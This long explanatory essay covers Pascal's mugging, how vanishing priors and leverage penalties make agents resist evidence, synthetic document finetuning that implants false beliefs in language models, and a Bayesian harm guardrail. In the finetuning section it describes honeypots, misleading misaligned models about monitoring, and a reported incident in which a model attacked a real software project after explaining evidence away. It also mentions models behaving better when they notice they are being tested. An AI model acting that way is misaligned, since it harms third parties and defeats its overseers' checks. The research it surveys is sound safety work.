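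In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion 3s, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

Such a number is easy to describe, so a prior based on program length does not penalise it much. A smaller threat would be to kill a googolplex of people, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. If the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to specify, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹. The expected number of deaths is then 10 to the power of (10¹⁰⁰ − 301), an exponent practically unchanged from 10¹⁰⁰.

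Most people would laugh and walk away. Yudkowsky worries that an AI that simply maximised expected utility would not, because nothing in its program would make it reject the conclusion as absurd. The problem would arise even without a mugger. Among all the hypotheses the AI considers, there are always some with even higher stakes, so tiny differences between tiny probabilities would dominate every decision. The sum that defines expected utility might not even converge.

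An obvious fix is to make the prior shrink as fast as the stakes grow. If the agent assigns a probability of at most about 1/N to being able to affect N people, the expected number of people affected is at most about 1, whatever N the mugger names.

### Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky examined a problem with this repair in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). The mugger now offers to save a googolplex of people for five dollars. The agent refuses because its prior probability that the offer is genuine is 10 to the power of −10¹⁰⁰. It still refuses after the mugger tears open the sky and the whole street sees the mugger's giant image in the gap.

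Its arithmetic is correct. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so reaching even odds takes log₂(10) × 10¹⁰⁰ bits, or about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰. If the agent's eyes supplied a million bits of evidence per second, this would take about 10⁸⁵ centuries.

Even unlimited time would not help, because the agent always has a more probable explanation for what it sees. Suppose it gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to a permanent hallucination that would produce everything the mugger shows it. That hypothesis starts out far more probable than the mugger's honesty and predicts the same observations, so it remains more probable. The agent may accept that the sky is open and that the mugger has strange powers, but it will never accept that a googolplex of lives depend on its five dollars.

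The same fault appears with claims about physics as well as magic. In Yudkowsky's second scene, a physicist finds simple equations that exactly fit petabytes of telescope data on dark energy. If the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, and a war today could prevent those people from existing. An agent with this prior must therefore reject the equations. If a designer installed the prior to protect an AI from muggers, the AI would dismiss good physics whenever it implied enormous stakes. It would also be overconfident that its own mistakes could not matter that much.

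### Ways to avoid the cost

The economist Robin Hanson gave the shrinking prior a better justification. If the fate of N people depends on one decision, only a few of those people can control it. Someone who does not know which person they are should therefore assign a probability of roughly 1/N to being one of the few. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

When the stakes are the size of the visible universe, evidence can still overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky supposes that the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived will determine the fate of 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life, and puts the prior probability of being in such a position at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence, which a person can get by looking around a room on Earth.

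For larger stakes, the penalty oddly leads the agent to act on a claim it still considers almost certainly false. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more probable if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. The agent's probability that he is honest rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N, which is still negligible. But with N lives at stake, the expected benefit of paying is a billion lives, so the agent pays. The constant-reward agent did the opposite, believing in the flood but doing nothing about it. Yudkowsky finds the reasoning "a bit suspicious", but prefers it to ignoring the evidence.

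An attacker can also exploit the leverage penalty by forging a signal that the agent considers a one-in-a-billion event, which makes the agent act as if a billion lives were at stake. Yudkowsky would combine the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity, partly so that the expected utilities add up to a finite total. This reduces the attacker's influence. If the mugger's story takes 30 bits to specify, its prior falls by another factor of about a billion, and the expected benefit of paying falls to about one life.

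Yudkowsky also suggests that an agent should doubt its prior when it sees strong evidence for something it considered absurdly improbable. If the prior was 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the evidence favours the hypothesis by 10¹⁰ to 1, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of about 10⁻⁹⁰. Yudkowsky thinks the agent should instead suspect that it misjudged the prior or the evidence, because a well-calibrated agent should almost never meet such a case. He admits that the procedure is not fully specified. Ortoleva's method of switching priors after a surprise would be one way to specify it, but somebody has to supply a second prior that gives the mugger's claim a higher probability.

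A designer can also keep the prior unchanged and cap the utility. If no outcome counts for more than 10¹² lives, a prior of 10⁻¹⁸ that the mugger is honest makes the offer worth at most a millionth of a life, so the agent keeps its money. About 60 bits of evidence would raise that probability to one half, so the agent can still learn. The drawback is that the agent values saving 10¹² lives as much as saving a thousand times as many.

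*Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* raises an objection to this limit. It argues that if somebody is unsure whether value has a limit, the unlimited view dominates the calculation even if they give it only a little credence. A designer can avoid this by writing a fixed utility function into an agent. The problem is harder to avoid for a robot like the one in the off-switch game, which is unsure what people value and might give some probability to their values having no limit.

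A third option is for the agent to ignore, when choosing actions, any possibility whose probability is below a threshold such as one in a trillion. The agent's beliefs remain accurate, and ordinary evidence can raise a possibility's probability above the threshold.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that every way of refusing tiny chances of vast value has severe drawbacks. For example, suppose an agent can save one life for certain, and somebody repeatedly offers to multiply the number of lives by a thousand in return for cutting the probability of success by 0.1 per cent. Each trade looks excellent, but after 20,000 of them the chance of saving anybody is about two in a billion. An agent that won't accept that final gamble has to refuse one of the trades that led to it. Wilkinson adds that some ways of refusing these chances make the agent's choices depend on remote events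 that it cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

### The case for vanishing priors

Some people have recently defended extreme scepticism about huge stakes as the least bad answer. They point out that every learner needs assumptions that evidence cannot justify. Someone who considered all sequences of coin tosses equally likely, for example, would learn as little as Lindley's believer in the fair coin. People accept Occam's razor, the assumption that simpler explanations are more probable, because they could not learn from experience without it. Defenders argue that people should likewise accept a prior that shrinks as the stakes grow, because nobody could make sensible decisions without it. They add that this prior blocks only the argument that nobody can rule out a huge effect, and that good evidence for a large effect would still count. Some would go further and give infinite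 stakes a probability of exactly zero.

Critics call this motivated reasoning because it adopts a belief to avoid the unwelcome consequences of the alternative. They also think the comparison with Occam's razor justifies too much, because a prior that favours simplicity everywhere except for one pet theory would also let people learn and make decisions.

The comparison is also weak in a way that matters more to a designer. Occam's razor penalises a hypothesis for its length, and evidence can overcome that penalty. A theory that takes eight million bits to write down needs about eight million bits of evidence, which a sensor could in principle supply in eight seconds at a million bits per second. A penalty on the stakes is not limited by the length of the hypothesis, because a single sentence can describe a googolplex of people. The defenders are right that evidence would still count for moderately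 large stakes, but for the mugger's stakes their prior is in effect zero.

### Evidence never gathered and evidence never sufficient

Suppose an engineer forces each of three agents to take a test whose result is 99 times more likely if the agent's belief is false.

| Agent | Probability it gives to the truth | After a million steps by itself | After one forced test | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
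| Certain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogmatic | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Muggle | 10 to the power of −10¹⁰⁰ | practically the same | practically the same | practically the same |

The dogmatic agent would change its belief if it ran the test. The Muggle would need about 5 × 10⁹⁹ independent tests, and a hypothesis like the permanent hallucination would also account for their results.

These failures need different remedies. A mentor or a compulsory experiment can correct the dogmatic agent but cannot help the Muggle. A rule that makes the agent reconsider its prior after a great surprise could help the Muggle, because a hole in the sky is very surprising. The rule would never affect the agent in the corner of the grid, which loses one point per step, just as it expects.

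An engineer can look for the Muggle's fault before switching the agent on, by comparing its smallest priors with the most evidence its sensors could ever deliver. To find the dogmatic agent's fault, the engineer has to check what the agent expects from actions it never takes.

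## Language models trained to believe false facts

The dogmatic agent and the Muggle have priors over a list of hypotheses, which a designer could write down and edit. A large language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text, has no such list. Developers can still change what it treats as true by training it on documents that take a false claim for granted. They call this synthetic document finetuning (SDF), where finetuning means further training of an already trained model. SDF is the closest present systems come to Drahflow's plan of installing a false belief in an AI.

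It is unclear whether language models have beliefs in the way people do. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin et al., 2025) counts a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts.

### How the training works

Suppose a developer wants a model to believe that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The procedure has four steps:

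1. The developer describes, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, including the reasons for it and some of its consequences.
2. A language model picks out the key facts and lists the kinds of document that might mention each one, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
3. It writes thousands of these documents, then revises them so that they agree with the description.
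4. The developer trains the target model to predict the documents, just as if they were part of the web text it originally learned from.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 40,000 synthetic documents for each claim, averaging about 500 tokens, or word fragments. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without these measures, the model brought up the claim too often when answering unrelated questions. The documents for one claim cost about $80 to generate, or $16 with a cheaper model.

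The description in the first step lets the developer decide how the falsehood fits with everything else. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, somebody would have to decide whether a year on Earth would still be the same length. Drahflow left that work to the AI, which had to find its own explanation for the red wire.

When Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, invented ones or none at all, the strength of the model's belief hardly changed. It mattered more that the documents stated the claim clearly and did not contradict the description. A careful Bayesian would weigh the documents differently, trusting a well-known university more than an unnamed writer and soon suspecting that thousands of documents making the same surprising claim had a common source. The model typically came to believe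 the claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

### What researchers want it for

Wang and colleagues suggest several uses for implanted false beliefs. Developers could overwrite a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject with plausible falsehoods, so that it can't give people accurate information to misuse. Researchers who train misaligned models to study misalignment could give them chosen beliefs about themselves or their situation. They could also set honeypots, which are situations designed to make a misaligned model reveal itself, or mislead such a model about the security and monitoring around it.

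Wang and colleagues tested the overwriting and the honeypots in simple settings. Models trained on false information about hazardous topics almost always gave that information, even when the researchers used tricks to get around their safeguards. In the honeypot test, the implanted belief led models with harmful goals to take particular, detectable actions. The red wire is also a honeypot, but it destroys the AI instead of exposing it.

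Wang and colleagues note that developers can mislead a model about monitoring by making it less sure of its situation, without making it certain of a falsehood. Suppose a misaligned model would sabotage its developer's work only if it thought the chance of being caught was below 20 per cent. Raising its estimate from 5 to 30 per cent would stop it, even though it would still think it could probably get away with the sabotage.

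In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) are interested in safety tests. A model may behave better than usual if it notices that it is being tested, so evaluators might want it to believe that it isn't.

Critics object that developers also use finetuning to teach a model things they want it to rely on, so using it to teach falsehoods gives the model a reason to distrust everything it learns that way. This could matter later if people need a model to believe them, for instance when they offer it a deal. Developers could respond by telling the model that they have planted falsehoods about a named subject, without saying what they are. That might limit the distrust to that subject, but the model would have to believe what the developers told it.

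### How deep the beliefs go

A model might repeat a claim without using it, or drop it as soon as someone objects. Slocum and colleagues therefore measure belief depth, the degree to which a model treats an implanted claim like something it learned in its original training. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

| Class of claim | Example | Conflict with what the model knew |
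|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
| Event shortly before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts some of the training data |
| Subtle error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

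To find out whether a model used a claim, the researchers gave it tasks that depended on the claim without stating it. A model trained to believe in baking at higher temperatures had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models with SDF training generally relied on the false claim, though less often when it was egregious. The false law of gravity even affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But models that were only given the claim in their instructions also relied on it, so researchers can't use these tasks to tell whether a model believes a claim or is just playing along with it.

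The two kinds of model did respond differently when challenged. The researchers told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false, and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief only slightly in the SDF models, but substantially in those that had the claim only in their instructions. Next, a second language model argued for the truth over four turns of conversation, pointing out contradictions. The SDF models mostly kept their false beliefs, and often tried to persuade the other model by citing details from the invented world.

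Longer reasoning made no consistent difference either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and varied the length of its reasoning from nothing to about 1,200 tokens. They stopped there because longer reasoning became repetitive. In one case the model wrote that the common advice for cakes was 350°F but still chose 450°F. When it settled on an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely changed it, whether the answer was true or false.

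### Plausible and implausible claims

These results hold mainly for plausible claims. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were brittle. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and it used the law to solve physics problems. But when they showed it descriptions of this law and the real inverse square law and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the real one. A Bayesian agent could not behave like this, because it has a single probability for each law and uses it everywhere.

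Egregious claims also needed more varied documents. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of once on 40,000, belief in one egregious claim fell from 80 to 50 per cent, while belief in more plausible claims barely fell. The best predictor of success was the probability the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions, which explained roughly 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most measures.

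The successes with the most recent events are somewhat weaker evidence that the training worked. The researchers had chosen surprising true events to replace, so the original model often rated the false version as more plausible before training.

Slocum and colleagues also examined the models with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as input. They trained one probe to separate true statements from false ones about general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted claims. Except for the most egregious claims, the probe usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false.

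A stricter probe detected implanted falsehoods more reliably. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model. They trained the probe on statements that included all but one of these claims, tested it on the remaining claim, and repeated this for each claim. The probe detected most of the falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. It may have detected something other than disbelief, since synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

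*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that finetuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations in ways that reveal the subject. This should help engineers check a model for planted beliefs. However, Slocum and colleagues worry that an intelligent model that knew about synthetic document finetuning could use similar clues to work out which of its own beliefs are false.

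### A false fact supplied in the prompt

SDF requires a new round of training for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model to believe any claim placed between special tags in its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about many false claims, with each document preceded by the tagged claim it treated as true. They then tested the model on tagged claims it had never seen. They counted an answer towards the belief rate only if the model acted on the claim without citing the tag or its instructions as the source.

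On simple questions, the original model had a belief rate of 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and to 0.86 after 10,000. The training and test claims came from the same generator, which may have made the test easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after 100 training claims and about 0.6 after 4,000.

The models abandoned these beliefs more easily than those from SDF when a user twice insisted that reliable sources contradicted them. When they kept the beliefs, they sometimes explained the evidence away. Sutradhar and Roger gave one model the false claim that Bill Gates and Paul Allen founded Microsoft in Seattle in 1978, then pointed out that business records show an office in Albuquerque in 1975. The model replied that Albuquerque had been an early office and not the founding site, much as the agent with the broken shutdown link blamed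 its sensor.

A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, acted on about 90 per cent of the claims, but it did so without citing the tag in at most 20 per cent of cases, so it was mostly following the tag as an instruction. Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models could be harder to deceive because they have stronger prior knowledge and detect conflicts more easily. Slocum and colleagues found some evidence of the opposite, since SDF was more effective in larger models.

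### Training on the measure of belief

Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to stop the small model from mentioning the tag. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted on the claim and never cited the tag, even in its written reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The belief rate rose, and on some tests it matched the rate for SDF. But the reward was almost identical to the measure of belief, so the model may only have learned not to reveal where the claim came from. Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against the measure makes the results harder to trust.

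They therefore examined the model's activations using a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the computation into the words they point towards. They counted how often "false", "wrong", "mistaken" and similar words appeared. These words were common when the original model processed a tagged falsehood. In the trained model, both before and after the reinforcement learning, they were about as rare as for true claims. This is some evidence of belief, although a model that had learned not to assess tagged claims at all might produce the same result.

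### Losing track of what is real

Implanting a single false claim can damage a model's judgement about unrelated things. Sutradhar and Roger measured this with a test from Peter Nutter and colleagues (2026). They asked a model whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real or fictional, and recorded the probability it gave to "real". They ran separate tests for famous fictions such as Hogwarts and for newly invented names. The score is the average probability for the real things minus the average for the fictional ones.

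For example, a model that gives 0.95 to the real things and 0.05 to the fictional ones scores 0.9. If training raises the figure for the fictional ones to 0.6, the score falls to 0.35.

Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained by SDF on a single claim lost the ability to make this distinction, while the model trained on many tagged claims kept most of it. The tagged training included some true claims and ordinary questions, which may have preserved the ability. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed for any of the models, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the loss.

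This side effect is a drawback in a safety method because a model that confuses real things with fictional ones may also misjudge whether its actions will affect real people.

### Does a changed belief change what the model does?

The oven code shows that an implanted belief can guide a model's actions when the model has no reason to act against it. Safety depends more on cases where the belief conflicts with finishing a task.

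Researchers studied such a case after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real, unrelated software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. The model had described the project's maintainer as a simulated character. If that false belief caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack.

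Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the episode in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four, the model usually said when asked that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run.

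Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between belief and conduct depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

An agent can correctly believe that an action would harm a real person and still give that harm too little weight. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to finishing a task and −0.5 to harming a real person, and p is its probability that the person is real. It values an attack that would finish the task at 1 − 0.5p, which is still 0.5 when p is 1. A developer could therefore make the agent certain that the person is real without preventing the attack.

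Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing the task distorts how the model weighs the evidence. They looked for 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all those they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. Mythos 5 seems to have explained evidence away so that it could carry out a plan, unlike the agent with the broken shutdown link, which did so to maintain a fixed belief.

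An explicit instruction not to attack had more effect than the facts. When Järviniemi and colleagues added one, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. They added it to the 16 pieces of information, so the experiment doesn't show how well the instruction would have worked alone. The result is also far from the guarantee that a hard-coded rule is supposed to give.

All of these experiments used simulated cybersecurity tasks and supplied the facts as text instead of training the model to believe them. SDF might have changed the model's behavior more, since it produces deeper beliefs than instructions do. But if the model gives too little weight to harm, a deeper belief about the victim would not help.

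Later Anthropic models attacked far less often in a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios. They also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. Evaluators hope an implanted belief could solve this problem. Sutradhar and Roger made a first attempt with their tagged claims, but the tag did not clearly work better than the same text in ordinary instructions.

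Developers can also use synthetic documents to teach a model how to act without teaching it anything false. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. This helped reduce misbehaviour in a test using fictional dilemmas. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

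### A strong disposition instead of a fixed probability

No step in SDF sets a probability to 0 or 1. A language model gives each possible next token i a score sᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. The exponential of a finite score is always above zero, so, apart from rounding errors, no token gets a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If "450" scores 10 points more than "350", the model prefers it by about 22,000 to 1. Anything later in the conversation that shifts the difference by 10 points brings the two back to even odds.

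Further training on the false claim doesn't produce certainty either, because training raises the target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The value of 1 − p is 0.5 when p is 0.5, but only 0.001 when p is 0.999.

These are also probabilities of words, and a model can express the same claim in many ways. They do not combine into a single degree of belief that a developer could measure or fix.

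Resistance to argument also doesn't show that an agent is certain. Suppose an agent gives a false claim a probability of 0.99, then receives a warning that would be ten times more likely if the claim were false. Its probability falls to about 0.91, but an observer who saw only its answers might think the warning had no effect. Armstrong's assassination denier would keep its belief whatever the evidence, whereas the model trained on the false law of gravity abandoned that law when it saw the real one described alongside it.

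A developer can't easily predict which situations will undo an implanted belief. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent on a long task may come across evidence for the truth, reason about it and stop believing the falsehood. Slocum and colleagues' tests used four-turn debates and reasoning of up to about 1,200 tokens, much less text than an agent reads and writes in hours of work.

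## A harm guardrail that needs the truth among its hypotheses

A designer can have a system consider many theories and limit what an AI may do based on the credible theory that predicts the most danger, instead of deciding what a language model should believe and planting that belief. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that works this way. The guardrail is a separate program that checks each action an AI proposes and blocks those that look too dangerous.

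They compare the guardrail to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the others may outvote that member. If it adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, it cannot underestimate the risk. The guardrail does much the same, but ignores theories that the data have made too improbable.

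### Which theories count

Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant proposes raising the pressure in a tank. The guardrail has three theories about the tank, and each gives a probability that the action will cause harm.

| Theory of the tank | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Worn | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Cracked | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The probability of harm, averaged over the posterior, is about 0.012. A guardrail that blocked actions when this average exceeded 0.02 would let the AI go ahead.

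Bengio and colleagues' guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It counts a theory as credible if the theory's posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α at 0.05, only the sound and worn theories qualify. The higher of their estimates is 0.01, so the guardrail allows the action. With α at 0.01, the cracked theory also qualifies, the highest estimate becomes 0.5, and the guardrail blocks the action.

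### The bound

Let H be the event that harm occurs, x the proposed action, and δ the probability of failure that the designer is willing to accept. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × P(true theory)

where P(true theory) is the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

P(H | true theory, data, x) ≤ max P(H | theory i, data, x)

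where the maximum runs over the credible theories. The AI's own actions may influence the data. But the theorem assumes that the theories form a list, that the guardrail calculates the posterior exactly and, above all, that the true theory is on the list with a positive prior.

The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior does not rise on average. For example, suppose a coin is fair, and an observer gives equal odds to it being fair and to it landing heads 90 per cent of the time. The reciprocal starts at 2, then rises to 2.8 if the coin lands heads or falls to 1.2 if it lands tails, so its average is still 2. A positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. With a prior of 0.1 and δ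 at 0.05, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that it never falls below 0.005. If α is below this bound, then with the same probability the true theory always counts as credible, and the highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the true one.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent data that doesn't need α. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its estimated probability of harm and adopts the theory with the highest product. In the tank example, this is the theory that the tank is cracked. With enough data, the adopted theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data that takes.

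### Tiny priors and zero priors

The condition on α becomes stricter as the prior of the true theory shrinks. The table uses δ = 0.05. Its last column shows how long a false but alarming theory stays credible if it starts with a probability of 0.1 and each test counts against it by a factor of ten.

| Prior of the true theory | α must be below | Tests before the false theory drops out |
|---|---|---|
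| 0.1 | 0.005 | 2 |
| One in a million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, for a theory 1,000 bits long | 5 × 10⁻³⁰³ | 302 |
| 0 | No value works | – |

A tiny prior on the true theory therefore doesn't break the guarantee, but the guardrail then has to account for very improbable theories, some of which will predict disaster from almost any action. If the prior is zero, there is no guarantee. For example, if the tank's real fault is a blocked relief valve and no theory includes that fault, every credible theory may give a 0.001 probability of harm when the true probability is 0.5.

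The designer also cannot check the condition, because calculating the prior of the true theory would require knowing which theory is true. In practice, α is a guess about how low that prior might be.

Evidence never rules out some alarming theories. One example is a twin from Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which predicts disaster only if the agent leaves its usual policy. If the guardrail counts such a theory as credible, it will never let the agent depart from that policy. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate which actions are harmless.

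The same persistence can be useful. Suppose one theory defines harm by what really happens and another by what the sensors record. As long as the sensors work, the two make the same predictions, so the evidence cannot rule out either. With a low enough α, the guardrail keeps both. If the theory about real harm counts tampering with the sensors as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before anyone has seen an example of tampering.

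### Exploding levers

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game played on a machine with ten levers. Each lever has up to ten features, and its average payout is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the agent initially assigns them equal probability. If a single payout exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 games.

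They compared their guardrail with one that averages harm over the posterior and one that is given the hidden list. Their guardrail blocked almost everything when α was near zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. As α approached one, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as the averaging guardrail, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. Even the guardrail given the hidden list did badly when it was set to allow a risk of 0.1 per pull, because 25 pulls at that risk give a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

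The theorem covers only the cautious end of this range. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a δ of 0.05 requires an α below 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee when α is above about 0.001. The guardrail still overestimated harm more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly for the safer levers. When a lever's true harm probability was 0.5, a guardrail with a high α usually underestimated that probability.

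The hidden list was also always one of the 1,024 that the agent considered. The experiment therefore shows what the agent loses through caution when the truth is among its hypotheses, but it doesn't test how the guardrail behaves otherwise.

### When no theory is true

Bengio and colleagues say that, for independent data, their result on where the posterior settles can be adapted to cases where the true theory is not among the hypotheses. The adapted result would replace the true theory with the theories that have the lowest KL divergence from it, as in Berk's theorem. They also describe a case like the one Brody simulated, in which the posterior never settles because two false theories are equally far from the truth.

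A theory can be close to the truth in this sense and still be dangerously wrong about harm. Suppose the tank leaks once in 10,000 readings, and half of the readings are high. One theory is right about how often readings are high but puts the chance of a leak at one in a million. Its divergence from the truth is about 0.0005 bits per reading. Another is right about leaks but predicts that 53 per cent of readings will be high, so its divergence is 0.0026 bits. In the long run the posterior settles on the theory that underestimates leaks a hundredfold, because leaks are too rare for that error to add much to its divergence.

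Later work in the same research programme addresses parts of this problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it, and warns that a world model trained to find one best explanation is sometimes overconfident. An AI that plans with such a model may discover "false treasures", which exist only in the model. Keeping a probability distribution over explanations should make this less likely. However, a neural network has to find the explanations first, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that its search may miss whole groups of probable ones. A theory that the search never finds has the same effect on the guardrail as one with a prior of zero.

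Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give every causal model in their system a positive prior, but they still require at least one of these models to be correct. They defend this requirement by noting that natural language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length can express every known scientific theory. This answers the worry about zero priors well, but they also want a prior that exponentially favours short descriptions, so a long true theory may start with a tiny prior.

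Bengio and colleagues' guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with withholding it. Answers that each pass this test can still add up to a large risk. If each answer doubles the odds of harm and the limit is slightly more than double, ten answers in a row can raise the probability of harm from 0.001 to about 0.5. They therefore separately assume that the whole series of answers is safe enough.

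Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is small if dangerous predictors are rare among those that fit equally well, and if training doesn't favour them. "Dangerous" here means dangerous according to the ideal Bayesian posterior, and they say their theorems do not establish whether that posterior accounts for the hazards that matter.

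### A set of priors

Suppose the engineers who write the guardrail's prior see no reason to expect a certain hazard and give it a probability of zero, but don't quite trust themselves. Robust Bayesian analysis lets them say so. The statistician James Berger defined it, in words that *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) quotes, as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". Instead of one prior, the engineers use a whole set:

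prior = (1 − ε) × base + ε × anything

The base is a person's best guess, and ε is the share of it that they think could be wrong. Berger and Berliner (1986) study sets of this form in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*. They assume only that a person knows enough to specify a class of priors, and they look for conclusions that change little across the class.

Every prior in the set produces its own posterior. The highest probability that any of them gives to the hazard is its upper probability, and the lowest is its lower probability. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, give formulas for both, which they credit to a 1973 paper by Peter Huber. Let b be the posterior from the base prior alone, and let e be ε/(1 − ε). Then

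upper = (b + e × r) / (1 + e × r)

lower = b / (1 + e × s)

Here r is the largest factor by which any hypothesis that includes the hazard predicted the data better than the base prior did, and s is the corresponding factor for hypotheses without the hazard.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the base prior assigns the hazard zero probability. The highest probability that any prior in the set assigns to the hazard is then 0.01, or odds of 1:99. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises those odds to 100:99, a probability of about 0.50. The lowest prior probability is zero, because the 0.01 can go entirely to other hypotheses, and it stays at zero after the same evidence.

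| Likelihood ratio in favour of the hazard | Base prior 0: lower to upper | Base prior 0.001: lower to upper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0 to 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.011 |
| 100 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.99 |

A guardrail that acts on the upper probability can therefore respond to a hazard that the engineers ruled out. Huber wanted robustness to "prevent an uncertain prior from overwhelming the observational evidence". The upper probability has this robustness, but the lower probability does not, because a base prior of zero keeps it at zero whatever the evidence. Even with a base prior of 0.001, strong evidence brings the upper and lower probabilities together.

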